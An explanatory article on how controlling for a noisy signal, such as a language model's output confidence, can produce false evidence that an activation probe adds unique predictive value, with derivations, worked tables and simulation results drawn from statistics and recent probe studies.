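# Why statistically controlling for one AI model signal can give false evidence about another

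## What does it mean to control for one model signal while studying another?

Statistical control is a set of methods for testing whether one measurement predicts an outcome beyond what another measurement already predicts. Epidemiologists and psychologists have long used it, and people who evaluate AI models now apply it to model signals. A model signal is any number that an evaluator takes from a model or its output, such as the probability a language model assigns to its answer, the confidence it states in words, a benchmark score, or a score from another model acting as judge. These signals overlap heavily, so a new one can predict mistakes very well and still be of no use to an evaluator who already has an older one that is easier to obtain. To check for this, evaluators statistically remove the influence of the older signal, called the control signal, and look at what remains.

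Researchers usually control for one signal while studying another when they are trying to predict a model's wrong answers. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, about 1,750 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and tried to predict which answers were wrong. They used two predictors. One was a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to estimate some quantity from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between its input and its output). The other was a baseline built from everything visible outside the model: the question, the chosen option, agreement between repeated samples, and output confidence. Output confidence means any measure of certainty computed from the model's output probabilities, such as the highest probability it gives to any next token. They scored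 each predictor by AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly drawn right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The baseline reached 0.747 and the probe 0.792.

By those two figures, the probe is the better detector. But an evaluator who already has the baseline needs to know how much adding the probe improves it. Together they reached 0.806, a gain of about 0.060 over the baseline alone. Li and colleagues then added the full text of the model's response to the baseline, since Llama tends to explain its choice, and the gain from the probe fell to 0.039, although the probe had not changed. On a second task, where the model had to recall the catalogue numbers of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, the probe alone scored much higher than on the first task (0.915) but added only 0.004, because the baseline already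 scored 0.971.

Comparing the two signals' scores would not have shown whether the probe adds information beyond the other signal. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) used a probe to predict whether an irrelevant detail in a physics problem would lower a model's confidence in the right answer. The probe scored 0.760, against 0.727 for a classifier fitted to the model's output entropy, a difference too small to tell from chance. But two signals with equal scores may catch the same cases or quite different ones. Even a probe that scores lower can be useful. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence beat the probe at spotting errors in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters, yet each of those six probes could still have improved a predictor that combined both signals.

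### Signals and what they stand for

People mostly care about the highest token probability as a sign of something they can't observe directly, such as how uncertain the model really is. That unobserved quantity is called the construct, and the signal is an attempt to measure it.

There are many ways to measure a model's uncertainty. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) computed six uncertainty signals from the same token probabilities. Three used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. These were the peak entropy over the whole answer, the average entropy over the whole answer, and the average over the first twenty tokens. The others were the lowest top-token probability in the answer, the average gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model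 produced. Researchers could report any of these as "the model's uncertainty", even though they can rank the same answers differently.

Probes have the same problem. Goel and colleagues fed models chains of arithmetic in which an earlier step was sometimes silently wrong. In every model they tested, a probe distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, yet the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the corruption would lead to a wrong answer, so "failure detector" would have been the wrong name for it. Such names are common. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses "confidence probe" for a probe trained on labels of whether the final answer was right, and cautions that trace length, answer form and problem difficulty also predict those labels.

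A signal can miss its construct in two ways. One is random noise. The classical model of measurement error writes an observed signal Z as

Z = T + e,

where T is the stable value that the signal would settle on over many repetitions and e is noise with an average of zero, unrelated to T. The reliability of the signal is the share of its variance that comes from T:

reliability = var(T) / var(Z).

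Suppose an evaluator asks a model many times how confident it is in each of its answers, with some randomness in the sampling. T is the average stated confidence for an answer, and single replies scatter around it. If T has a variance of 80 across answers and the scatter adds 20, a single reply has a reliability of 80/(80 + 20), or 0.8.

The other way is proxy error, the gap between signal and construct that remains even when the signal has no random noise. For example, a model may have high confidence in a fact that can be worded in several good ways. Its output probability then spreads over the wordings, so the highest token probability is low. Recomputing it gives the same value, but that value is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the fact.

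High reliability therefore doesn't show how large the proxy error is. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained the same probe on GPT-2, an early and small language model, from twenty random starting points. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.993, so the choice of starting point evidently adds very little noise. This agreement doesn't show that the scores track the quality of the model's decisions. To his credit, Carmichael defines "decision quality" narrowly, as the part of the model's prediction loss that his control signals leave unexplained. Psychologists have debated the same issue for decades over intelligence tests. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* recounts the objection that correcting a correlation for unreliability, and then calling the result the true relation between two constructs, assumes that the test measures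 the construct, which is the point in dispute.

### How the removal works

Suppose an imaginary model gives four answers. For each answer, X is the score from an error probe, Y is how bad the error was, and Z is output uncertainty, which is higher when output confidence is lower. Every value is a difference from the average.

| Answer | Z: output uncertainty | X: probe score | Y: severity of error | X after removing Z | Y after removing Z |
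|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last two columns come from residualizing, which means regressing a variable on the control signal and keeping only the unexplained part. In this table, the best straight-line prediction of X from Z is Z itself, and subtracting it leaves 1, −1, 1, −1. The best prediction of Y is twice Z, and subtracting that leaves 3, −3, −1, 1. Neither of these columns is correlated with Z.

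The partial correlation between the probe score and the severity of error is the correlation between those two columns of leftovers. It is 0.45 here, down from 0.71 for the raw columns. An evaluator who prefers a slope can regress the leftover Y on the leftover X, which gives a slope of exactly 1.

Multiple regression gives the same slope without computing leftovers, by fitting Y from X and Z at the same time. For these four answers the best fit is Y = X + Z, so the coefficient on the probe is again 1. The two methods agree for any data, a result econometricians call the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces it to the statistician Udny Yule in 1907 and stresses that it is pure linear algebra, with no assumption about where the data came from. (The usual standard errors differ slightly between the two methods and need a correction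 for the number of control variables.) The theorem guarantees that the methods give the same coefficient, but it doesn't establish what that coefficient measures.

There is one more way to put the result. R-squared is the share of the variance in the outcome that a regression explains. Output uncertainty alone explains 0.444 of the variance in Y, and the two signals together explain 0.556. The increase, 0.111, is the probe's unique variance. On its own the probe explains 0.5, so most of what it predicts, output uncertainty predicts as well (the division into unique and shared parts has complications of its own, which come later). Dividing the increase by what the control signal had left unexplained gives the square of the partial correlation:

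(0.556 − 0.444) / (1 − 0.444) = 0.2 = 0.45², up to rounding.

If the coefficient on the probe is zero, the partial correlation and the unique variance are zero too, so a paper can report any of the three to answer the same question.

### Which side to residualize

Residualizing only the predictor is safe and saves a step. Regressing the raw Y column (5, −1, −3, −1) on the leftover X still gives a slope of 1. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise says that only residualizing the predictor is crucial.

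Residualizing only the outcome generally gives a different answer. Regressing the leftover Y (3, −3, −1, 1) on the raw X (2, 0, 0, −2) gives a slope of 0.5, half the right value. The leftover Y has no correlation with Z, so the part of X that follows Z cannot help to predict it. But that part still counts towards the variance of X, and the slope is a covariance divided by that variance. With one predictor and one control signal, the slope comes out as

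(coefficient from multiple regression) × (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between predictor and control signal. In the table r² is 0.5. If a probe and output confidence correlated at 0.9, the shortcut would report 19 percent of the correct coefficient. In this simple case the mistake always makes the probe look weaker than it is. With several predictors it can go either way, and Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, showed that the habit had produced biased coefficients in accounting research, and that it can lead to false positives as well as missed effects.

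Recent studies of language models control for variables in different ways. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) residualized the predictors. He regressed each of 2,560 activation values on prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and trained a probe on what was left to predict whether the model's code would pass its tests. The AUROC dropped from 0.881 to 0.842, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. Carmichael residualized the outcome, as the faulty shortcut does, to build his probe's labels. The shrinkage does not affect his reported figures, though, because they are partial correlations of ranks with both sides residualized. Other papers leave the procedure unclear. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tests whether the separation between two groups of activations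 predicts how easily researchers can steer a model. It describes its partial correlations as correlations of the separation measures "with the residuals", which could mean either procedure. If the separation measures were not residualized, the reported values are somewhat lower than true partial correlations.

All of these identities come from ordinary least squares. The same reasoning applies when the improvement is measured as a gain in AUROC, as Li and colleagues do, instead of an increase in R-squared, but no exact formula relates that gain to a partial correlation. Linear residualizing removes only the linear influence of the control signal, so a curved relation between prompt length and some activation value would partly remain after Di Cicco's procedure.

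### Two claims from one regression

Suppose the probe passes, and something remains after the evaluator has removed output confidence. People draw two quite different conclusions from this.

The modest claim is that adding a given measured signal to a given set of others improves prediction. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to predictive gains for the tasks, models and learning procedures they used. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) is just as careful. Adding activations to log-probabilities improved its prediction of correct answers by 0.153 AUROC, but by only about 0.05 once the baseline also included features of the question. The author takes this to mean that question features predict much of what the probe predicts, and makes no claim about how much of the information in the activations is about difficulty. A predictive claim depends on the baseline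 and may fail on new data, but an evaluator can check it directly on held-out cases.

The more ambitious conclusion is that the construct behind the first signal, meaning the thing it measures, carries information that the construct behind the control signal lacks. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for claims that a measure, or the construct behind it, predicts an outcome beyond what others already predict. The trouble comes from moving from a claim about measures to a claim about constructs. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They predicted whether a model, shown its own answer, would judge it correct. The log-probability of the answer gave an AUROC of 0.668, and adding the model's stated confidence raised this to 0.832. That is a large gain from adding one measured signal to another, but they go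 further and say that it rules out a "first-order account", in which one internal signal produces both the answer and the confidence in it. This is a claim about the model's internals, and average log-probability is only one measure of the internal signal in question. (They also altered activations directly, which is a different kind of evidence.) Di Cicco similarly moves from measure to construct when he describes what remains after removing prompt length as "genuinely the representation's own".

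The regression output does not distinguish between these claims. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that researchers use the same test of a partial correlation to rule out a confounder, to look for a direct effect beyond a mediated one, and to show incremental prediction. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) explain that a regression does show whether a measured variable makes a significant contribution to it. The error comes when researchers apply that result to the constructs, which nearly all of them do because they chose the measures to represent constructs.

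If output confidence measures the model's uncertainty badly, a probe that makes up for the deficiency is still useful to an operator who wants to catch more wrong answers. The construct claim is much more prone to false positives than the claim that the probe helps catch errors, because the probe may be measuring the same uncertainty that the evaluator believes they have removed.

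## Why does a noisy control leave a false unique effect?

More people drown in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because hot weather encourages both swimming and ice cream. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated this pattern for 120 summer days. Ice cream sales and pool deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 when they controlled for the recorded temperature. Then they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, on a seven-point scale. They gave these ratings a reliability of 0.40, which they call fairly typical for a single question in psychology. With this control, the partial correlation was 0.33 and highly significant, as though ice cream were connected with drowning beyond the effect of the weather. When they ran the simulation 10,000 times, the false effect appeared in 92 percent of the runs.

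The ratings fail as a control because days with the same rating did not all have the same temperature. Some of the days people rated 5 were hotter than others, and the hotter ones tended to have more ice cream sales and more deaths. Controlling for the rating removes the differences between a 5 and a 6 but leaves the differences among the 5s. Epidemiologists use the term "residual confounding" for the influence a construct still has after controlling for an imperfect measure of it. Everyone already knows that the remaining ice cream effect is false, but an evaluator who finds a partial correlation of 0.33 between a probe and a model's errors has no prior knowledge that shows whether the effect is real.

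### Deriving the false effect

Let T be a model's real uncertainty about an answer, X a probe score, Y the severity of the error in the answer, and Z output uncertainty, which the evaluator uses as the control signal. Suppose X and Y are related only through T, so among answers with the same real uncertainty, the probe score does not predict the severity of the error. The probe then has no unique effect beyond uncertainty, and a sound method should find none. Suppose also that Z has random noise but no proxy error, so its stable value is T.

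Rescale every variable to have an average of zero and a variance of one. Then

X = r_XT T + e_X

Y = r_YT T + e_Y

Z = √a T + e_Z

where r_XT and r_YT are the correlations of the probe and the outcome with T, and a is the reliability of Z. (The share of Z's variance that comes from T is the square of √a, which is a.) The three leftover terms are unrelated to T and to each other.

Because T is the only thing these variables have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with T:

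r_XY = r_XT r_YT

r_XZ = √a r_XT

r_YZ = √a r_YT

The partial correlation of X and Y, controlling for Z, depends only on these three numbers. The textbook formula is

(r_XY − r_XZ r_YZ) / √[(1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²)].

Substituting the three products gives a numerator of r_XT r_YT − a r_XT r_YT, so the whole expression becomes

r_XT r_YT (1 − a) / √[(1 − a r_XT²)(1 − a r_YT²)].

The construct T produces all of the correlation between probe and outcome, but the control removes only the fraction a of that correlation from the numerator. The result is zero only if the control is perfectly reliable (a = 1), or if T is unrelated to the probe or the outcome and so produces no correlation to remove.

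Suppose the probe correlates at 0.8 with the model's real uncertainty, and error severity correlates at 0.6 with it. The raw correlation between the probe and error severity is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The table below gives the results for control signals of different reliability, along with the probe's slope in a multiple regression. The correct value in the last two columns is zero in every row.

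| Reliability of Z | r_XZ | r_YZ | Partial correlation of X and Y | Regression slope on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Most psychologists would consider a reliability of 0.9 very good, but it still leaves a partial correlation of 0.09, which becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. The formula also comes close to the ice cream result. If sales and deaths each had a correlation of 0.7 with temperature, their raw correlation would be 0.49, and controlling for ratings with a reliability of 0.40 would leave a partial correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.33 in the published batch of 120 days.

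*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* derives the square of the same expression and proves that it falls steadily as the control becomes more reliable. Under these assumptions, a more reliable control signal always leaves a smaller false effect, and even an unreliable one leaves a smaller false effect than no control at all.

### How much a noisy control removes

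It is tempting to think that a control with a reliability of 0.7 removes 70 percent of the confounding. In the regression slope it usually removes a good deal less. Kimball (2019), in *Adding a Variable Measured with Error to a Regression Only Partially Controls*, proved that in large samples the slope with a noisy control is a weighted average of the slope with a perfect control and the slope with no control at all. The weight on the perfect control is

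signal / (signal + noise),

where the noise is the variance of the random error in Z. The signal is the variance of Z's stable part, but only as much of it as the other predictors do not already explain.

At a reliability of 0.7, the stable part of Z has a variance of 0.7 and the noise has a variance of 0.3. The probe already explains 64 percent of the stable part (0.8 squared), which leaves a signal of 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.252. The weight is 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.3), or 0.46. The slope therefore moves 46 percent of the way from 0.48 to zero, which gives the 0.26 in the table.

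The better a probe measures the construct that the evaluator is trying to remove, the more it seems to measure something else. If the probe correlated with real uncertainty at 0.95 instead of 0.8, it would explain 90 percent of the stable part of Z, the weight would fall to about 0.19, and the false partial correlation would rise from 0.22 to 0.33. This problem may well affect evaluators who train a probe on thousands of activation values and then control for a single number, such as the highest token probability.

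*The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) splits the same bias into three components: how strongly the unmeasured construct affects the outcome, how noisy its proxy is, and how closely the proxy is related to the predictor of interest. In the example here, multiplying the three gives the false slope of 0.26. An evaluator can calculate the last component directly from the two signals. If the probe and the control signal are strongly correlated, even modest noise in the control could cause a large bias.

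### Noise in the probe or the outcome

Researchers often mention measurement error as a limitation and add that it would only have weakened their findings. That is true of random noise in a single predictor. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, suggest that familiarity with this simple case falsely reassures analysts, because noise in a control can make another predictor's effect look stronger.

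Adding noise to the probe lowers r_XT, and adding noise to the outcome lowers r_YT. Neither change can turn a zero into something else. If the control is perfect, the partial correlation in the model above stays at zero however noisy the other two variables are, and if the control is imperfect, noise in the probe or the outcome makes the false effect smaller. Brunner and Austin give a more general formula for the false slope. Write T_X and T_Z for the stable parts of the probe and the control signal, and suppose that only T_Z affects the outcome, with a coefficient β. In large samples the slope on the probe settles at

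β × [cov(T_X, T_Z) × var(e_Z) − var(T_Z) × cov(e_X, e_Z)] / D,

where D is a positive number that grows with the noise in either signal. When the errors are independent, the second term in the brackets is zero, and the false slope depends on the product of two things: the covariance between the stable parts and the noise in the control. Noise in the probe enters only through D, so it shrinks the false slope without ever creating one.

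Noise in the probe weakens a real unique effect by more than the probe's reliability would suggest. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026), which concerns repeated observations of the same units, points out that the relevant figure is the reliability of the part of the predictor that the controls leave unexplained. Suppose a probe has a reliability of 0.9 and a control signal explains 45 percent of its variance. Residualizing removes stable variance but none of the noise, so the reliability of the remainder is (0.9 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.82. The same paper treats error in a control as a separate source of bias, which can push the coefficient of interest in either direction.

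These two kinds of noise explain why Westfall and Yarkoni found that false effects were most common when reliability was moderate. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* traces the pattern to their giving the predictor and the control the same reliability. When both are very noisy, the predictor hardly correlates with anything, so there is little false effect. In the running example, if probe and control share one reliability, the false partial correlation is 0.14 when that reliability is 0.1, climbs to about 0.21 at 0.4, and falls to 0.08 at 0.9. The rise comes entirely from the improvement in the probe, so it doesn't show that improving a very bad control makes the false effect larger.

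### The threshold reliability

An evaluator can't use the formula for the false effect directly, because it contains correlations with the unobserved T. But the evaluator can work backwards from the observed correlations to find the threshold reliability, which is how reliable the control signal would have to be for the apparent unique effect to be exactly zero.

If X and Y are related only through T, then r_XY = r_XT r_YT. The observed correlations with Z are smaller than the correlations with T by a factor of √a, so r_XT = r_XZ / √a and r_YT = r_YZ / √a. Multiplying these gives r_XY = r_XZ r_YZ / a, and so

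threshold reliability = r_XZ r_YZ / r_XY.

Suppose a paper reports that its probe has a correlation of 0.48 with the outcome and 0.67 with output uncertainty, and that output uncertainty has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome. These values are from the table's row for a reliability of 0.7. The paper would report a partial correlation of 0.22. The product of the two correlations with output uncertainty is 0.336 before rounding, and 0.336 / 0.48 = 0.7, so a reader could calculate that a reliability of 0.7 in the control signal would account for all of the partial correlation.

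The same calculation applies to the four imaginary answers in the earlier demonstration of residualizing. The probe had a correlation of 0.71 with both the severity of error and output uncertainty, and those two had a correlation of 0.67 with each other. The threshold is 0.67, so the slope of exactly 1 would be wholly false if a third of the variance in output uncertainty were noise.

If the control signal is more reliable than the threshold, part of the unique effect survives, but it is smaller than the paper reported. If it is less reliable, the real relation has the opposite sign. With the three correlations above and a true reliability of 0.6, the partial correlation controlling for T itself would be about −0.21, while the paper reports +0.22. Lord (1972), in *Significance Test for a Partial Correlation Corrected for Attenuation*, warned that we cannot safely infer even the sign of a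 partial correlation between true scores from the observed one. Brunner and Austin produced such reversals in a simulation with 500 cases in each data set, a control with a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.9 between the two constructs, and a true coefficient of 1 on the control's construct. As the true coefficient on the other predictor rose from about −0.76 toward zero, the standard test increasingly found a significant positive effect.

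If the threshold is above 1 or below 0, random noise in Z can't have produced the apparent effect, because the false effect in this model always has the same sign as the raw correlation and is never larger. A threshold below r_XZ² or r_YZ² also rules out noise. A signal with independent noise can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, so a reliability that low would contradict the data. In the running example, the lowest possible reliability is 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so noise could still explain the effect.

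Papers that give a standardized regression slope for the probe (the slope when every variable has a variance of one) but leave out r_XY contain enough information too. The raw correlation is

r_XY = slope × (1 − r_XZ²) + r_XZ r_YZ.

Whether a real signal's reliability is above its threshold is a separate question, which usually takes repeated measurements to answer.

### The expected adjusted effect

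Instead of solving for the reliability, an evaluator can assume one and calculate the false effect that it would produce. Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, give the formula for a standardized regression slope:

expected adjusted effect = r_XZ r_YZ (1 − a) / [a (1 − r_XZ²)].

It follows from the derivation above after replacing r_XT r_YT with r_XZ r_YZ / a, so that everything except a is observable. In the running example it gives 0.336 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.552) = 0.26, which accounts for the entire observed slope. If the reliability were 0.9 and the three correlations were the same, the expected false slope would be only 0.07, and most of the observed 0.26 would need another explanation.

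Sorjonen and colleagues applied the formula to a published study of older patients with heart failure, which had concluded that frailty and depression were each associated with quality of life after adjusting for the other. Frailty had an adjusted slope of −0.39 on physical quality of life (standard error 0.10) and a correlation of 0.66 with depression. If the depression measure had a reliability of 0.7, we would expect a slope of −0.31 even if frailty had no independent association with physical quality of life. The expected slope would be −0.18 at a reliability of 0.8 and −0.08 at 0.9. The finding could therefore be mostly real or mostly false, depending on the reliability of the depression measure, which the regression doesn't include.

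They also allow for sampling error by replacing the observed slope with the end of its confidence interval nearest zero, then calculating how reliable the control must be for even that value to exceed the false effect. For frailty and physical quality of life, this raises the required reliability from about 0.65 to 0.79. Across the four associations in the study, the stricter requirement ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. They concede that the original measures may well have been that reliable, and that the method handles only one predictor and one confounder at a time, which limits its practical use.

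That limitation matters for AI evaluations, which often control for several signals at once. Brunner and Austin note that estimates with more than two predictors are still biased, but in a complex pattern, because errors in different variables can magnify or offset one another. A threshold calculated for one control signal at a time is then only a rough guide.

### When the assumptions fail

The threshold formula assumes that the errors in the signals are independent. Brunner and Austin illustrate how this assumption can fail with a survey in which people who exaggerate how much they exercise also under-report how much they snack. Errors in model signals can be related too. If an evaluator reads a probe score and an output probability from the same sampled answer, an odd phrase in that answer may shift both.

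Positively correlated errors in the probe and control make the false effect smaller. In the running example, with a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in X and Z would lower the false partial correlation from 0.22 to 0.13. But these errors also increase r_XZ, which raises the calculated threshold from 0.70 to 0.87. A reader who knew that the true reliability was 0.7 would then wrongly conclude that the probe's real unique effect was negative. Errors shared by the probe and the outcome are a bigger problem for the claim that the probe has a unique effect, because they add directly to r_XY and controlling for uncertainty would not remove them even if the control were perfect.

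The formula also assumes straight-line relations, but the outcome in many evaluations is whether an answer was right or wrong, which evaluators analyse with logistic regression. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* states that its derivation doesn't readily extend to such models, but the underlying problem does. Brunner and Austin simulated 1,000 data sets of 250 cases with a yes-or-no outcome, again using a control with a reliability of 0.5 and constructs correlated at 0.9. Logistic regression wrongly found a unique effect in 957 of them. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the threshold reliability is best treated as an approximation, but there is no reason to expect the false effect to go away.

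### An old result

Statisticians have known about this problem since at least the 1930s. Stouffer (1936), in *Reliability Coefficients in a Correlation Matrix*, worked out how partial correlations change as researchers improve their measures by adding parallel versions of each test, and stated the usually unstated assumptions about accuracy behind ordinary partial correlation. Brunner and Austin report that by 1938 the statistician Ronald Fisher was warning scientists about the problem in his standard textbook. Kahneman (1965), in *Control of spurious association and the reliability of the controlled variable*, gave the general formula, which Sorjonen and colleagues reproduce. Its numerator is r_XY − a r_XT r_YT, and setting r_XY equal to r_XT r_YT turns it into the expression derived above. Linn and Werts (1971), in *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement*, repeated the warning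 for partial correlation and analysis of covariance.

The error had political consequences around the same time. Early analyses of Head Start, an American preschool programme, found that children who attended its summer-only version did worse on an educational test than those who had not, even after controlling for socioeconomic status. Some concluded that the programme was harmful. As Brunner and Austin recount, Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher objected in 1970 that the analysts had measured socioeconomic status with error, so controlling for it had not made the two groups comparable. Later analyses that modelled the error ruled out any harmful effect, leaving a dispute over whether the programme had helped.

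Biologists encountered the same problem in gene data. *A single determinant for the rate of yeast protein evolution* includes an appendix on spurious partial correlations, which reverses the threshold calculation by solving for how much noise in the controlled variable would produce a partial correlation at a given significance level. Brunner and Austin call their paper a story about "something everyone knows, but few seem to appreciate", and seventy years of repeated warnings suggest they are right.

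## How often does this produce false findings, and why do larger samples make it worse?

A false effect becomes a false finding only if it is statistically significant. The usual test divides the estimate by its standard error, which is roughly how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next, and the result counts as significant if the ratio is above about 2 or below about -2. When there is no effect and the method is sound, this happens in 5 percent of samples. But noise in a control signal can make the estimate approach the wrong value as the sample grows. Meanwhile, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the ratio keeps growing. With enough data, the test falsely shows a unique effect almost every time.

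Brunner and Austin proved this for regression with two predictors, whatever the distribution of the variables. The only exceptions are the cases in the previous section, where noise in the control creates no false effect.

Psychologists rarely have samples big enough to approach this limit. People who evaluate language models often do, because a model makes a prediction at every token and each token can count as a case. Carmichael's standard budget is 350 token positions per activation dimension, or more than 700,000 tokens for a model with 2,048 dimensions.

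Suppose the control signal in the running example has a reliability of 0.99, far better than most psychological tests. The false partial correlation is then

0.48 × 0.01 / √[(1 − 0.99 × 0.64)(1 − 0.99 × 0.36)] = 0.0099.

This effect is tiny, but with 100,000 tokens the standard error is about 0.0032, so the effect is 3.1 standard errors from zero and counts as significant. The table below gives the approximate chance of a significant result at different sample sizes. That chance should be 0.05 at every size.

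| Reliability of control | False partial correlation | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.61 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.81 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

These figures treat every token as an independent case, but tokens from the same document resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* has a similar problem, because several answers to one question are not independent, and it resamples whole questions when calculating confidence intervals. This kind of resampling gives a more accurate standard error but does not reduce the bias, so the error rate still approaches 100% as the sample grows, only more slowly.

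In addition to testing significance, Carmichael treats any partial correlation of 0.15 or less as no detectable signal, because random and shuffled probes can score near that level. With this threshold, the 0.01 in the bottom row of the table would not count as a signal, but the 0.22 in the top row would.

### Error rates in simulations

Westfall and Yarkoni calculated, for several typical kinds of study, how often the standard test wrongly finds a unique effect. They gave the predictor and the control the same reliability. They also set the correlation between the two constructs equal to the correlation between the control's construct and the outcome, and the second column shows this shared value.

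| Cases | Correlation | Error rate at reliability 0.4 | Error rate at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

The correlations get weaker down the table, which hides part of the effect of sample size. At a reliability of 0.4, the false partial correlation is about 0.035 with 3,000 cases and only 0.015 with 30,000, but the smaller one is statistically significant more often. If the larger study also had correlations of 0.3, it would produce a false finding almost every time.

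The previous section explained why false effects are most common at moderate reliability. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, the error rate usually peaks at a reliability between 0.3 and 0.7. When the correlations are weak, the false partial correlation is roughly proportional to

√a × (1 − a),

where a is the reliability that predictor and control share. This is largest when a is one third. Stronger correlations move the peak higher.

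Brunner and Austin varied the two reliabilities separately in a much larger simulation. They combined five sample sizes, five correlations between the constructs, three strengths of relation between the control's construct and the outcome, five reliabilities for each signal, and four distributions. They generated 10,000 data sets for each of the 7,500 resulting conditions. The predictor under test had no unique effect in any condition. As the control's reliability fell from 0.95 to 0.50, the average error rate rose from 0.14 to 0.61. As the tested predictor's reliability fell by the same amount, the average error rate fell from 0.43 to 0.31. The choice of distribution made almost no difference.

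The next table gives some of their results for signals with a reliability of 0.90, where the control's construct explains half the variance in the outcome. (The article prints the wrong correlations above its columns. The University of Toronto's *Introduction to Regression with Measurement Error* (2023), a set of lecture slides by Brunner, has the right ones.)

| Cases | Constructs uncorrelated | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.90 |
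|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The test was wrong in all 10,000 data sets when the control's construct explained three quarters of the variance, the constructs correlated at 0.90, and there were 1,000 cases. Evaluators usually control for output confidence because it overlaps with the probe, so the two could easily measure constructs this closely related.

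Shear and Zumbo (2013) also showed by simulation, in *False Positives in Multiple Regression*, that the error rate can approach 1.00 in situations common in educational and psychological research. They attribute this to a mismatch between researchers' data, the model's assumptions and the inferences researchers want to make. Sorjonen and colleagues estimated an error rate of 0.78 with 500 cases and a control variable with a reliability of 0.4.

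The number of published findings that are false is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often the true effect is zero. *A multicollinearity and measurement error statistical blind spot* reports that, among the information-systems papers it found that used regression or a related method for path analysis, a third were in the "danger zone" for false positives. Westfall and Yarkoni suspect that many, perhaps most, claims of incremental validity in the social sciences lack adequate support, though they add that this doesn't make the claims wrong.

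### Changes of method that do not help

Switching to logistic regression does not avoid the problem, as the previous section described. Brunner and Austin also tried Cox regression, which analyses the time until an event, and it found a false effect in 994 of 1,000 data sets with only 100 cases in each.

Converting the control to ranks can introduce an error. Brunner and Austin replaced the values of a control that had no random noise with their ranks, and found a false effect in 544 of 1,000 data sets. Ranks discard the distances between values, so a straight line fitted to them doesn't remove all of the control's influence. Many AI researchers, including Carmichael, use Spearman partial correlations, which differ from this simulation because they rank every variable. But random noise in a signal also changes its ranks, so ranking doesn't fix the original problem.

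Median splits, which divide cases into "high" and "low" groups, are worse still. Brunner and Austin mention unpublished work in which two groups gave more false positives than three, and three more than four. Sorting answers into high and low confidence and then testing a probe within each group is very similar, because confidence still varies inside each group.

Balancing the data does not help either. In another simulation, Brunner and Austin randomly discarded cases until every combination of two yes-or-no variables was equally common, which left the two variables uncorrelated. The test still gave a wrong result in 919 of 1,000 data sets, because the constructs that the variables measured were still correlated.

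Some researchers add fixed effects, which give each group of observations its own baseline. *Measurement error, fixed effects, and false positives in accounting research* finds that adding many fixed effects can make false positives more likely. They can remove much of the real variation in a control but leave its noise, which makes the control less reliable. The same could happen when an evaluator gives each question its own baseline to hold difficulty constant, if a model's confidence varies much less between answers to the same question than between questions.

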